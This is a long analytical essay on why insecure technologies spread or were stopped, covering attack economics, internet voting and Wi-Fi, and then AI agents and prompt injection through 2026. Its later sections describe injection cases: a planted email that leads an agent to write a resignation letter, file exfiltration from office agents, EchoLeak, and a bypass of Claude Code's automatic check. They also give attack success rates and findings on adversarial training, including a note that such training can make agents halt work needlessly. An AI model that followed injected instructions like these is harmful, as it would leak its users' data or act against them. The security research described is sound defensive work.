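Buyers would probably have been more cautious if most of them had been robbed. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm each year even though many neglect basic precautions. When someone faces a determined enemy, their security is only as strong as its weakest link, as specialists often say. But criminals who attack millions of people at once need an attack that is profitable on average, and many weaknesses don't allow one.

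The paper's example is a bank account that a stranger could get into by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Suppose learning each name takes $1 of a criminal's time, and one account in a thousand can be robbed this way, yielding $100. Attacking a million people would cost $1 million and bring in $100,000, because the criminal can't tell which accounts are vulnerable before spending the money. The attack is profitable only if the cost per person falls below 10 cents.

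*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* also distinguishes attacks that take almost no effort per extra victim from attacks that take effort for each one. Attackers who must work on each victim reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are visibly much richer than average. The break-in at RSA and the forged invoices sent to Facebook and Google were attacks of this kind. Attackers also interfere with each other, and *Small World* shows that several attackers hunting for victims in the same population always extract less in total than one would alone.

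This helps explain why forged email did so little damage for twenty years. Forgery was easy, but few recipients could send money to a stranger online, and the early network had only thousands of users. Mirai's operators had a cheap attack and a service to sell. The theory explains less about the Windows worms of 1999 to 2003. Nobody is known to have made money from Melissa, Code Red or Slammer. A person who releases a worm for amusement does not need to cover costs, so buyers who had felt safe because attacking them was unprofitable had no protection from vandals.

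This kind of safety also lasts only while attacks remain expensive. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a 2025 paper in which Carlini and colleagues calculate an attacker's gain as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw. They argue that if language models make that cost collapse, it will become worthwhile to attack thousands of niche programs that nobody bothered with before.

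### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, thinks the people who did not wait were right. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he observes that experts had been warning of giant computer disasters for thirty years without one happening, while the world economy did well on insecure machines. He thinks people cannot build secure systems and could not live with them if they did, because daily life needs more flexibility than a formal system allows.

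His favourite example is the faxed signature. While engineers in the 1980s worked on digital signatures that nobody could forge, businesses adopted fax signatures, which were easy to forge. Fax signatures worked because a single forged fax could seldom do much harm. A forger would also have had to fake the phone calls, meetings and bank transfers that surrounded it. Companies that now telephone a known number before paying into a new account are guarding against forged emails in the same way.

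In 2019 Odlyzko put the argument more bluntly in an essay called "Cybersecurity is not very important", long extracts of which are reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019). He asks whether any cyber disaster has hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. The usual estimates support him, since the NotPetya malware of the same year cost about $10 billion, by a White House estimate, and the hurricane roughly $90 billion. He adds that most organisations had not adopted simple protections that had existed for decades, and nothing terrible had followed. In an interview with Communications of the ACM he described security as important but not urgent, though he conceded that companies that had lost large databases of personal data "now see that they were wrong".

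Past losses are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. A reader who signed as JohnnyS made this objection under the security writer Bruce Schneier's post on the essay, noting that a few extreme events may cause most of the total damage. Suppose a disaster costing $5 trillion has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The average cost is then $100 billion a year, five times Rao and Reiley's estimate for spam in America. Yet the chance of thirty years without such a disaster is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Thirty quiet years would therefore be unsurprising, and would be little evidence of whether the risk was worth taking. Such a disaster may still be unlikely, but the quiet years don't rule one out.

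The record also omits some losers. Small firms that closed after an attack are missing from the accounts of those that muddled through, and a country's economic growth doesn't show what particular people lost. Another reader, GregW, complained that Odlyzko had neglected external costs, and gave connected home devices as the example. A decision can look sensible in a maker's accounts because other people bear the losses.

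Odlyzko told his interviewer that a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" would surely come, and he wanted organisations to prepare by keeping backups and planning their recovery. Tom Johansmeyer argues in War on the Rocks that such events are likely to stay smaller than natural disasters because people can reverse much of the damage. Cleaning infected computers takes less time than rebuilding a town. This reasoning applies to Slammer, but less well to stolen secrets or money.

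Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepted much of Odlyzko's account of the past but worried that it would not hold as computers gain autonomy and control physical things, because mistakes could then kill people. This is a reason to doubt that recovery will stay cheap, but it does not change the explanation of the earlier cases.

### When waiting would have been rational

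*Market failure of secure software*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, lists why software makers neglect security. They earn money only when the product ships, the first product often becomes the standard, customers cannot measure security, makers have no legal liability, and patches cost little. Sellers would have reason to wait under the opposite conditions. They would have to pay for most of the harm, or lose sales to rivals that buyers could recognise as safer. They would also have to lose few customers by delaying, and the product would have to be hard to repair after sale, so that a mistake at launch was expensive.

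Liability alone may not be enough, because a company can lose only what it owns. If the maker in the worked example had $50 million in assets, it would still do better to launch at once and risk bankruptcy, even if a court could order it to pay for all $200 million of the damage. The small firms behind many cheap cameras are in that position. Their products were also among the hardest to repair, which gave everyone except the seller more reason to prefer waiting.

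Competition can push makers to repair flaws faster or slower. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that the time a vendor took to patch a flaw depended on the other companies that shared it, both rivals and companies in other markets. But this is competition over repairs to products people already have.

Buyers had a simpler decision than sellers. Suppose email is worth $500 a year to Ana and a successful fraud would cost her $1,000. She should wait only if the chance of fraud is above 50% a year, and for most people it has never been close to that. Waiting would also cut her off from everyone who did not wait. She can instead reduce the risk by refusing to send account numbers by email, which keeps nearly all of the $500. Waiting makes sense only if she cannot separate the dangerous uses from the rest, or if she could not recover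 from a single loss.

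## Cases in which known insecurity did stop or slow a technology

Some governments have cancelled or withdrawn internet voting on security grounds, although Estonia has used it for twenty years. Wi-Fi is a mixed case, since some institutions banned it while homes bought it. The histories of email, Windows, Flash and home devices cannot show what happens when insecurity holds a technology back, because all four reached mass use. Both sets of cases were picked for their outcomes.

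### SERVE, cancelled in 2004

American soldiers and citizens abroad vote by post, and their ballots sometimes arrive too late. The US Defense Department commissioned a $22 million system called the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE) to let them vote from any Windows PC with a web browser. The 2004 trial was to cover 50 counties in seven states and collect up to 100,000 real votes. It was meant partly to test whether a similar system could serve all six million eligible voters.

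Eight outside experts reviewed SERVE, the Pentagon's internet voting project. In January 2004 four of them, David Jefferson, Aviel Rubin, Barbara Simons and David Wagner, published a report urging the Pentagon to shut it down. Shortly afterwards the Pentagon decided not to use SERVE in that year's election, citing security concerns.

*Analyzing Internet voting security* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004) describes an attack that would leave few traces. The voter's browser checked only that the site had a valid certificate, which an attacker could also get. An attacker who got between voters and the server could show them a copy of the site and watch how they voted. Those who voted the way the attacker wanted would go on to the real site, while the others would finish a fake session and believe they had voted.

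Suppose 10,000 people vote through the attacker's copy, half for each candidate, and the attacker discards one in ten of the votes for one candidate. The count is then 5,000 to 4,500, and turnout appears 5% lower, which officials could easily blame on lack of interest. The margin in Florida, one of the seven states in the trial, was 537 votes in the 2000 presidential election.

The four critics admitted that nobody could estimate the probability of an attack, but they argued that attacks would be easy, that one person could affect tens of thousands of votes, and that officials might never find out. They also worried that if the trial seemed to go well, most people would take that as proof of security and the system would expand, even though an undetected attack looks the same as no attack. The critics agreed that overseas voters needed better support, but they thought no redesign of SERVE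 would help, because the weaknesses were in the PC and the internet.

The Pentagon continued to pursue internet voting. In October 2006 the same four people published *Internet Voting Revisited*, about the security and identity theft risks of a later Defense Department system for overseas voters.

### Washington, D.C., 2010

Washington, D.C.'s elections board planned to let overseas voters return ballots through a website in November 2010. It published the source code and, shortly before the election, ran a mock vote that anyone could try to break. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes a University of Michigan team's attack on the system during that test.

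Voters filled in a ballot as a PDF file and uploaded it. To encrypt the file, the server ran a command that included part of the file's name. As in SQL injection, an attacker could put a command in that text and the server would run it. The team found this flaw after reading the code for a few hours, and within 48 hours of the system going live they had almost complete control of the election server.

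The team replaced every ballot with one of its own. The server had kept unencrypted copies of the originals in a temporary folder, and its logs let the team match nearly all of them to voters. The team also found a 937-page file of letters to real voters, with the PINs for an election that was to begin days later. They made the page that thanked each voter play their university's fight song, but officials still took nearly two business days to notice the attack.

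The board then dropped online return, the dangerous step. Overseas voters could still download a blank ballot, but they had to print it and mail it back. Downloading was harmless, and it replaced the mailing of blank ballots, which had been the slower half of the process for many voters.

Wolchok and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which an election authority had let researchers attack a system that was about to go live. They counted 19 US states that already used some form of internet voting in 2010. In New South Wales, Australia, uninvited researchers found a serious flaw in the state's system while voting was under way in 2015. The state still took more than 280,000 votes online, about 5% of the total.

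### Switzerland stopped, then started again

Swiss cantons (states) had been running limited trials of internet voting since 2004. By early 2019, four used a system from Swiss Post and six used one developed by Geneva. Swiss Post was preparing a new version with *universal verifiability*, which lets outside observers check that the count matches the votes cast. It released the source code and invited hackers to attack the system from 25 February to 24 March 2019.

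Researchers who read the voting system's code found a flaw in how it checks votes. The system shuffles the encrypted ballots to hide who cast which vote, then produces a mathematical proof that none has changed. The flaw could have let an insider alter votes and still produce a proof that passed. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*, the flaw affected only the new version and did not help anyone break into the system.

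By the end of March, a flaw had also been found in the system already in use. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international news service, reported that it concerned *individual verifiability*, a voter's ability to confirm that the system has recorded their vote correctly. The Chancellery called this a key component and withdrew Swiss Post's system from the May vote, but let the six cantons using Geneva's system continue. Geneva had already decided to give up its system because of the cost, and withdrew it later that year, so security was not the only reason online voting stopped.

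The federal government postponed its plan to make online voting a regular option. From July 2021 it had outside experts examine Swiss Post's redesigned system, and their first reports, in April 2022, found it much better but still in need of substantial work. Three cantons resumed trials in June 2023, four years after the withdrawal. Federal rules now require a permanent reward programme for people who report flaws. Moneycab's *Graubünden weitet E-Voting-Angebot auf 48 Gemeinden aus* reports that at most 30% of a canton's voters may vote online.

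In March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt lost 2,048 online votes because officials could not open the electronic ballot box. No attack was involved. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* reports that officials tried three USB sticks, all with the correct code, and none worked. The Chancellery blamed the handling of the sticks and cleared Swiss Post's system. The votes were encrypted to keep them secret, so officials could not read them.

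Basel-Stadt suspended its trials for the rest of the year, but the other cantons continued theirs, and Lucerne and Neuchâtel joined them. Five cantons offered online voting on 29 November 2026, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). PCtipp's *Estland führt Stimmabgabe per Smartphone ein* (2026) reports that the Chancellery had expected to admit about 222,000 people, just under 4% of the Swiss electorate. Swiss Post said that summer's public test found one high-risk issue but no critical flaw, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). After 22 years, Switzerland has online voting only for a small group chosen by the government.

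### Estonia went ahead

Estonia introduced online voting nationwide in 2005, and no country has used it more.

| Election | Votes cast online | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013, local | 133,808 | 21.2% |
| March 2023, parliamentary | 312,181 | 51.2% |
| October 2025, local | 270,818 | 45.6% |

The last line comes from figures on Valimised.ee, the official election site. Turnout and the mix of voters differ between local and parliamentary elections, so the drop from 2023 doesn't necessarily mean that people are turning away from the system.

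Foreign experts closely examined Estonia's internet voting system only after eight years of use. For *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014), Halderman, Hursti and colleagues watched the 2013 election as accredited observers and reviewed nearly 20 hours of official video. Staff had typed passwords in view of the camera. They had prepared the public's voting program on a PC with shortcuts to a gambling site and a file-sharing program. When a fault stopped them from writing the results to a DVD, they used a worker's own USB stick to move the files to an internet-connected laptop, while an audience member protested.

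The team objected mainly to the design, which gave outsiders no way to check the count, so the result depended on honest staff and uncompromised computers. The researchers built a copy of the system in a laboratory and stole votes with malware, in one attack on the voter's PC and in another on the machine that counted the votes. They advised Estonia to stop using the system. Springall, Finkenauer and colleagues (2014) repeated the criticism in a conference paper that November. By then, Estonians were casting more than 30% of their votes online.

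Estonia protects its online voting partly with a phone app that lets voters check their vote for up to 30 minutes after casting it. RIA's *I-voting* (2025), from the state's information security authority, reports that nearly 10% of online voters used the app in 2024 and that nobody detected an attack on the election systems. If malware changed 100 votes at random and one voter in ten checked, the chance that nobody would notice is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The app is a good defence against crude, large-scale fraud, but Halderman and colleagues had already found a way around it. Voters may vote again, and only the last vote counts, so malware can record a voter's PIN, wait until the checking period ends, and vote again the next time the voter inserts their identity card. In 2017 Estonia introduced a system that lets auditors check the count, which addressed part of the criticism, but malware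 on a voter's PC remains a danger.

Estonia has been stricter about voting by phone than by computer. On 29 October 2026 its electoral committee approved phone voting for the parliamentary election of March 2027, and its chair, Ingrid Kullerkann, considered the risks no greater than on a computer. The Supreme Court overturned the decision. ERR News' *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting* (2026) explains that voters would have had to get the program from Google's and Apple's app stores, which Estonia cannot supervise. The court held that such risks can damage confidence in an election even if nothing happens. It also thought that phones would raise turnout only slightly. Voting by computer continues, and the head of the electoral office intends to return to phones after the election.

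### Wi-Fi spread at home and met bans at work

The first Wi-Fi standard included a protection called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). WEP combines each packet of data with a *keystream*, a string of random-looking bits computed from the network's secret key and a 24-bit number that is sent openly with the packet. If *P* is the data and *K* the keystream, the radio sends C = P ⊕ K, where ⊕ means that each bit of *P* flips wherever *K* has a 1. Two packets with the same number use the same keystream, and an eavesdropper who combines them gets

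C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The keystream has dropped out. If the eavesdropper knows or guesses one message, the other follows.

A 24-bit number has only 16.8 million values. A busy network of the time, sending 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits per second, would use them all in about five hours. If the numbers are chosen at random, the chance that two packets share one passes 50% after about 4,800 packets, or roughly five seconds. Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner published this in early 2001. That August, other researchers showed how to recover the secret key from several million packets, and free programs that did this soon appeared.

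Households kept buying Wi-Fi equipment, and many never switched WEP on. Like most early email users, they faced little risk because an attacker had to target them one at a time, and with Wi-Fi the attacker also had to be within radio range. Some government offices and laboratories banned wireless networks because they had more to lose and already had wired ones. WPA replaced WEP in 2003 and ran on much of the existing equipment after an update. WPA2 followed in 2004 with stronger encryption, and from 2006 new products had to support it to carry the Wi-Fi label.

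The repair to Wi-Fi's WEP encryption came two years after it was broken, much faster than any of the repairs to email, but it did not reach every network. In 2005 thieves broke into the systems of the American retailer TJX, according to press accounts through a store's poorly protected Wi-Fi, and took more than 45 million card numbers over the following months. The payment card industry, which could refuse to deal with shops that ignored its rules, banned WEP from the middle of 2010.

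### Why these technologies waited

| Case | Who could refuse | Could anyone find and undo the loss? | Existing alternative | Expert scrutiny before launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERVE | Defense Department | Often not | Post | Yes | Cancelled |
| Washington, D.C. | Elections board | Often not | Post | Yes, an open attack | Online return dropped |
| Switzerland | Federal government | Only if verification worked | Post and polling stations | Yes, for the new version | Stopped for four years, then limited |
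| Estonia, computers | Parliament and electoral authorities | Only if verification worked | Polling stations | Foreign team came eight years later | About half of votes |
| Estonia, phones | Supreme Court | As above | Computers and polling stations | Yes | Blocked for 2027 |
| Wi-Fi in offices that banned it | Management | Not for stolen secrets | Cables | Yes, where the ban came first | Waited for a repair |
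| Wi-Fi at home | Each buyer | Usually not, but losses were small | Cables | Seldom known to buyers | Spread |

The kind of loss probably mattered most. A bank that suspects fraud can check its records with the customer and refund the money. Election officials can't do the same, because a secret ballot requires that nobody can connect a vote to a voter. They may have no way to tell which votes are false, and repeating an election is expensive and may change the result for other reasons. Expected losses are also hard to calculate if a successful attack may never be discovered, whereas a camera maker or an email user could at least guess at theirs.

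Stopping a technology also requires someone with the authority to stop it. One department could cancel SERVE, whereas nobody could have kept email off the internet in 1990. Election officials also meet most of the economic conditions for waiting, since they would be blamed for a disputed result and would lose no customers to a rival by delaying. Microsoft had similar authority over Windows XP's firewall but a strong commercial reason not to use that authority.

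These technologies were easier to refuse because alternatives existed. Soldiers could still vote by post, though the method was unsatisfactory, and offices without Wi-Fi could use cables. Browser makers removed Flash only once HTML5 could replace it. The testers also supplied their evidence while officials could still act on it without admitting a mistake in a past election.

Estonia does not fit this explanation well. Its authorities could have refused online voting and relied on polling stations, and experts told them to stop, but they kept the system. By then, about a fifth of voters were using it, and many Estonians were proud of it. Switzerland had also been voting online for years but did stop, possibly because its rules already required verifiability and officials could point out that the system had failed to meet that requirement. With so few countries to compare, the explanation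 is a guess.

SERVE therefore shows that insecurity can stop some uses of a technology while the same people, on the same computers, go on with others. Insecurity can likewise stop some uses of AI agents and not others, depending on the agent's permissions and on who decides. Someone who lets an agent sort their email chooses alone, as the buyer of a Wi-Fi router did. A ministry that considers letting an agent approve pension payments can refuse, has clerks who already do the work, and can hire people to attack the agent first. However, it could recover a wrong payment more easily than an election board could correct a false vote.

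## 2022 to 2026: AI agents were released while prompt injection remained unsolved

Companies began selling AI agents about two years after specialists publicly described prompt injection, and several warned when announcing their products that they had not solved it. The record covers only four years, compared with more than fifty for email, so harms that took decades to appear with other technologies may still emerge with agents.

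### What specialists knew, and when

In September 2022 the programmer Riley Goodside posted examples of a weakness in GPT-3, an OpenAI model. He instructed the model to translate a piece of text, but the text contained an order to ignore that instruction and write something else, and the model followed the order. On 12 September Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, and a few days later he wrote that he did not know how to solve it. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November.

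At first, few people had reason to worry about prompt injection. The attacker was usually the user, and the program could only write text, so the result of a successful attack was at most embarrassing. In February 2023, a paper by Greshake and colleagues described indirect attacks, in which someone other than the user places instructions in material the model reads. The paper also listed what attackers might do once models had tools, including stealing data and spreading the attack from victim to victim through messages that copy themselves.

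In June 2025 Willison called the most dangerous combination of permissions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that reads and answers Ana's mail has all three from the start, because her inbox holds letters from her bank, anyone can write to it, and a reply carries information out. Answering mail is also one of the first jobs that most people would give a personal agent.

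That August, Schneier wrote that no agent was secure against these attacks. OpenAI took much the same position in December. In a post about its Atlas browser, quoted by VentureBeat, it called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web. The company had trained a second model to hunt for attacks by trial and error. In one test, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to write the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI found this attack itself and retrained the agent.

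Research from 2026 suggests why training has not removed the weakness. Developers mark each part of a prompt to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or the model's own reasoning. In June, Willison described experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models judge the source of a text more by its style than by these marks. When they reworded their attacks so that they no longer resembled a model's private reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although the meaning stayed the same to a human reader. A model that relies on style can be deceived in the same way as Ana when she relies on the From line of a letter.

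Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) still calls prevention impossible in general but says developers are getting much better at blocking the attack in specific cases. A reader objected that the research behind the impossibility claim was about users who trick a chatbot directly, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The reader may be right, but companies released agents without waiting for such a model.

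### What companies released in the meantime

A browser agent clicks and types on websites for its user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025 to Americans who paid $200 a month. In test results OpenAI published at launch, the finished model still followed injected instructions in 23% of 31 scenarios, down from 62% without protections. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered its Claude for Chrome extension to 1,000 testers in August 2025 and also published test results. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them.

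| Date | Warnings and admissions | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Willison names the attack | None |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe planted text | Bing Chat, which reads web pages |
| November 2023 | None | Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and documents |
| January 2025 | OpenAI publishes the 23% figure | Operator |
| February 2025 | None | Claude Code, as a trial version |
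| June 2025 | Willison describes the lethal trifecta | None |
| July 2025 | None | Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, from the search company Perplexity |
| August 2025 | Schneier writes that no agent is secure | Claude for Chrome, for 1,000 testers |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's head of security calls the problem unsolved | Atlas |
| November 2025 | Google lists data theft among known issues | Antigravity, a coding tool with a browser agent |
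| December 2025 | OpenAI says a full solution is unlikely | Claude for Chrome, for all paying subscribers |
| January 2026 | Researchers demonstrate file theft from Claude Cowork | Claude Cowork, an agent for office work |
| May 2026 | Researchers demonstrate file theft from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork | Google announces Gemini Spark, an agent with access to mail, calendar and files |
| August 2026 | Rehberger publishes his attack on Claude Code | Claude Code's automatic check becomes the default |

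Companies often released agents and warned about their security problems in the same week. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" the day after Atlas launched. According to Willison, when Google released Antigravity, it kept a public list of known issues that included data theft and the running of an attacker's code through the browser agent. Researchers who reported either issue could not claim a reward because Google already knew about it.

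Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 to subscribers who paid at least $100 a month. Two days later, Willison reported that the security firm PromptArmor had found a way to make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker. Two days after that, Anthropic extended Cowork to the $20 plan.

### Competition as a motive

Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI released browser agents within 15 weeks of one another in 2025. Anthropic said at the time that it saw browser-using AI as inevitable because so much work happens in browsers. Sellers who believe someone will take the market anyway face the situation Anderson described, in which a safer product that arrives late may have no customers left. OpenAI had reportedly delayed Operator over prompt injection, but Anthropic had offered developers a similar ability since October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator with the problem unsolved.

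The timing of the launches is consistent with a race between companies but does not prove one. Several companies' models became good enough to operate a browser at about the same time, which would have produced a cluster of launches even without rivalry. Anthropic also gave a different reason for its small trial, saying that real use reveals attacks that laboratory tests miss.

Competition can also reward safety. Anthropic now publishes rivals' results beside its own when it reports how well a model resists injection, which suggests that some customers care. But according to VentureBeat, Anthropic broke down its results for Claude Opus 4.8 by type of use and other developers did not. Buyers comparing agents must therefore rely largely on figures that one competitor publishes about the others. They are still slightly better informed than someone choosing between two cameras in a shop, who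 has no security figures at all.

### How widely people use agents

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. A company counts as scaling once it has moved past trials in some part of its business, even if most of its staff do not use agents. In the 2025 survey, no more than 10% of companies were scaling agents in any single function, such as marketing or finance. Profits do not seem to explain the rise, since only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before.

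Programmers adopted agents fastest. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, and in April OpenAI said that its rival product, Codex, had more than three million weekly users. Both figures come from the sellers, but they are too large to come only from customers trying the products out. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that "almost every single person" in the company runs Claude Code in auto mode, Anthropic's name for its automatic check.

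In a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, only about a third said their organisations had bought dedicated tools against prompt injection and similar abuse. The rest had not or could not say. The survey was small, and it measured only purchases, so it did not count protections that companies can add without buying anything, such as limiting what their agents may do.

### Resistance depends on the setting

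Developers publish a safety report called a system card with each major model. Anthropic's cards include the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a test. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, against attackers who could revise their text after each failure, because almost any new model looks safe when tested on a fixed list of old attacks. The rates below are for models that reason at length before acting.

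| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards | Scenarios in which Opus 5 failed at least once, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use (the agent works the screen with mouse and keyboard) | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |

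The safeguards are separate programs that inspect incoming text before the model acts on it. In the browser test, another program checked each outgoing action, so an attack had to get past both. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* stresses that the zero result applies only when this auto mode is on.

Newer or more powerful models do not always resist prompt injection better. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of browser attempts against Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Haiku 5.5, a cheap model that followed in October, matched the expensive ones in some tests. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden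 commands* (2026) reports that it did worse than Anthropic's larger models on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, mainly in computer use.

The gaps between companies are larger. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reports that an attacker given 15 attempts succeeds at least once 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%, with the lowest rate for the most capable version. Gray Swan built the test, but Anthropic is reporting on its competitors. The average agent in daily use is probably more vulnerable to attack than the headline figures suggest, because many businesses choose cheaper models for routine work.

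These numbers do not form a trend over time because the tests keep changing. In late 2025 Anthropic measured 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in browser use without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The later Opus 4.8 scored 31.5% without safeguards, but on a new and apparently harder set of attacks. The coding figures in the table may also understate the vulnerability of Opus 5. Anthropic developed its coding attacks against older models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. However, real attackers seldom get 200 attempts at the same target, and repeated failures may expose them.

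### Why a small rate still matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares this formula with what testers measured. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from one test, and those for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from two others, so only the first three can be compared with each other.

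| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often prompt injection attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports the rates for Opus 4.6. The last rate reported for Opus 4.6 was still 57.1% with safeguards, but the model withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment.

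Repeated attempts raised the attacker's chances every time, but by less than the formula predicts, because the attempts are not independent. In some scenarios every attack fails, while in others a persistent attacker soon succeeds. For example, Opus 5's 0.54% rate in computer use corresponds to 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The rate was 7.5% (15 of 200) in that scenario and zero in the other 13. The average therefore understates the risk to someone who uses the agent in the vulnerable scenario.

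An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. If a stranger sends one planted message to a million agents, and each agent follows it with a probability of 0.2%, the expected number of hijacked agents is

1,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000

An attack success rate of 0.2% may sound negligible to one user, but it can be ample for an attacker who sends messages to millions of people. The pharmacy spammers behind the Storm botnet made one sale for every 12 million messages, and 0.2% is about 24,000 times that rate. The comparison overstates the attacker's prospects, because testers write better attacks than most criminals and make sure that the agent reads them, and hijacking an agent does not always yield money.

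A small true success rate can also produce a score of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. The browser test of Opus 5 had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, so if the attempts are independent, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/1,290, or 0.23%, at 95% confidence. If the ten attempts in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, 129 is the better value for *n*, and the limit rises to 2.3%.

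In one test outside the companies, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and trick it into revealing a secret. Willison reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded, which surprised him. He still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded. The calculation above supports his caution, because it covers only attacks like those that people tried. In August, Rehberger broke Claude Code's auto mode with a malicious download, a method that was not among the 720 injection attempts that had just failed.

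### More training attacks, weaker defence

Developers usually harden an agent by running an automated attacker, keeping the injections that work, and training the agent to ignore them. This seems to imply that an attacker that succeeds more often will supply better training material. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by running two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. The team retrained one copy of the model on each program's successful injections, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained against.

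| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate against the original model | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, under the strongest new attack | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports the same result in three of the team's four tests. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by repeating it. Both programs contain a rule that favours variety, but the rule compares wording, so an attack program can satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The agent may then train on thousands of versions of a few tricks and remain vulnerable to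 the rest.

The evidence is limited. If the two copies were equally strong, a gap as large as 19 against 11 out of 40 would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The team chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, and a model as small as Qwen3-4B may behave differently from the ones that companies sell. The study also does not show that adding attacks to an existing collection weakens a defence, because it compared collections from two different programs. It does suggest that buyers learn little from hearing that a company trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks, unless the company also says how many kinds of attack were among them.

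He and colleagues then changed the reward so that the attack program earned more for a technique it had not used before. They also trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. This check helps the agent ignore an injected order in an email and still use the rest of the email, whereas a chatbot asked for something harmful can simply refuse. Training that only punishes hijacking can teach the agent to stop work whenever anything looks odd.

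With both changes, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, according to Zorz. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% compared with 61.86%.

### Demonstrations

Most of the publicised attacks on agents came from researchers who reported them to the maker first. The best known is EchoLeak, which Aim Security published in June 2025. A single email could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out a company's internal data. The recipient did not have to click on anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to read the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

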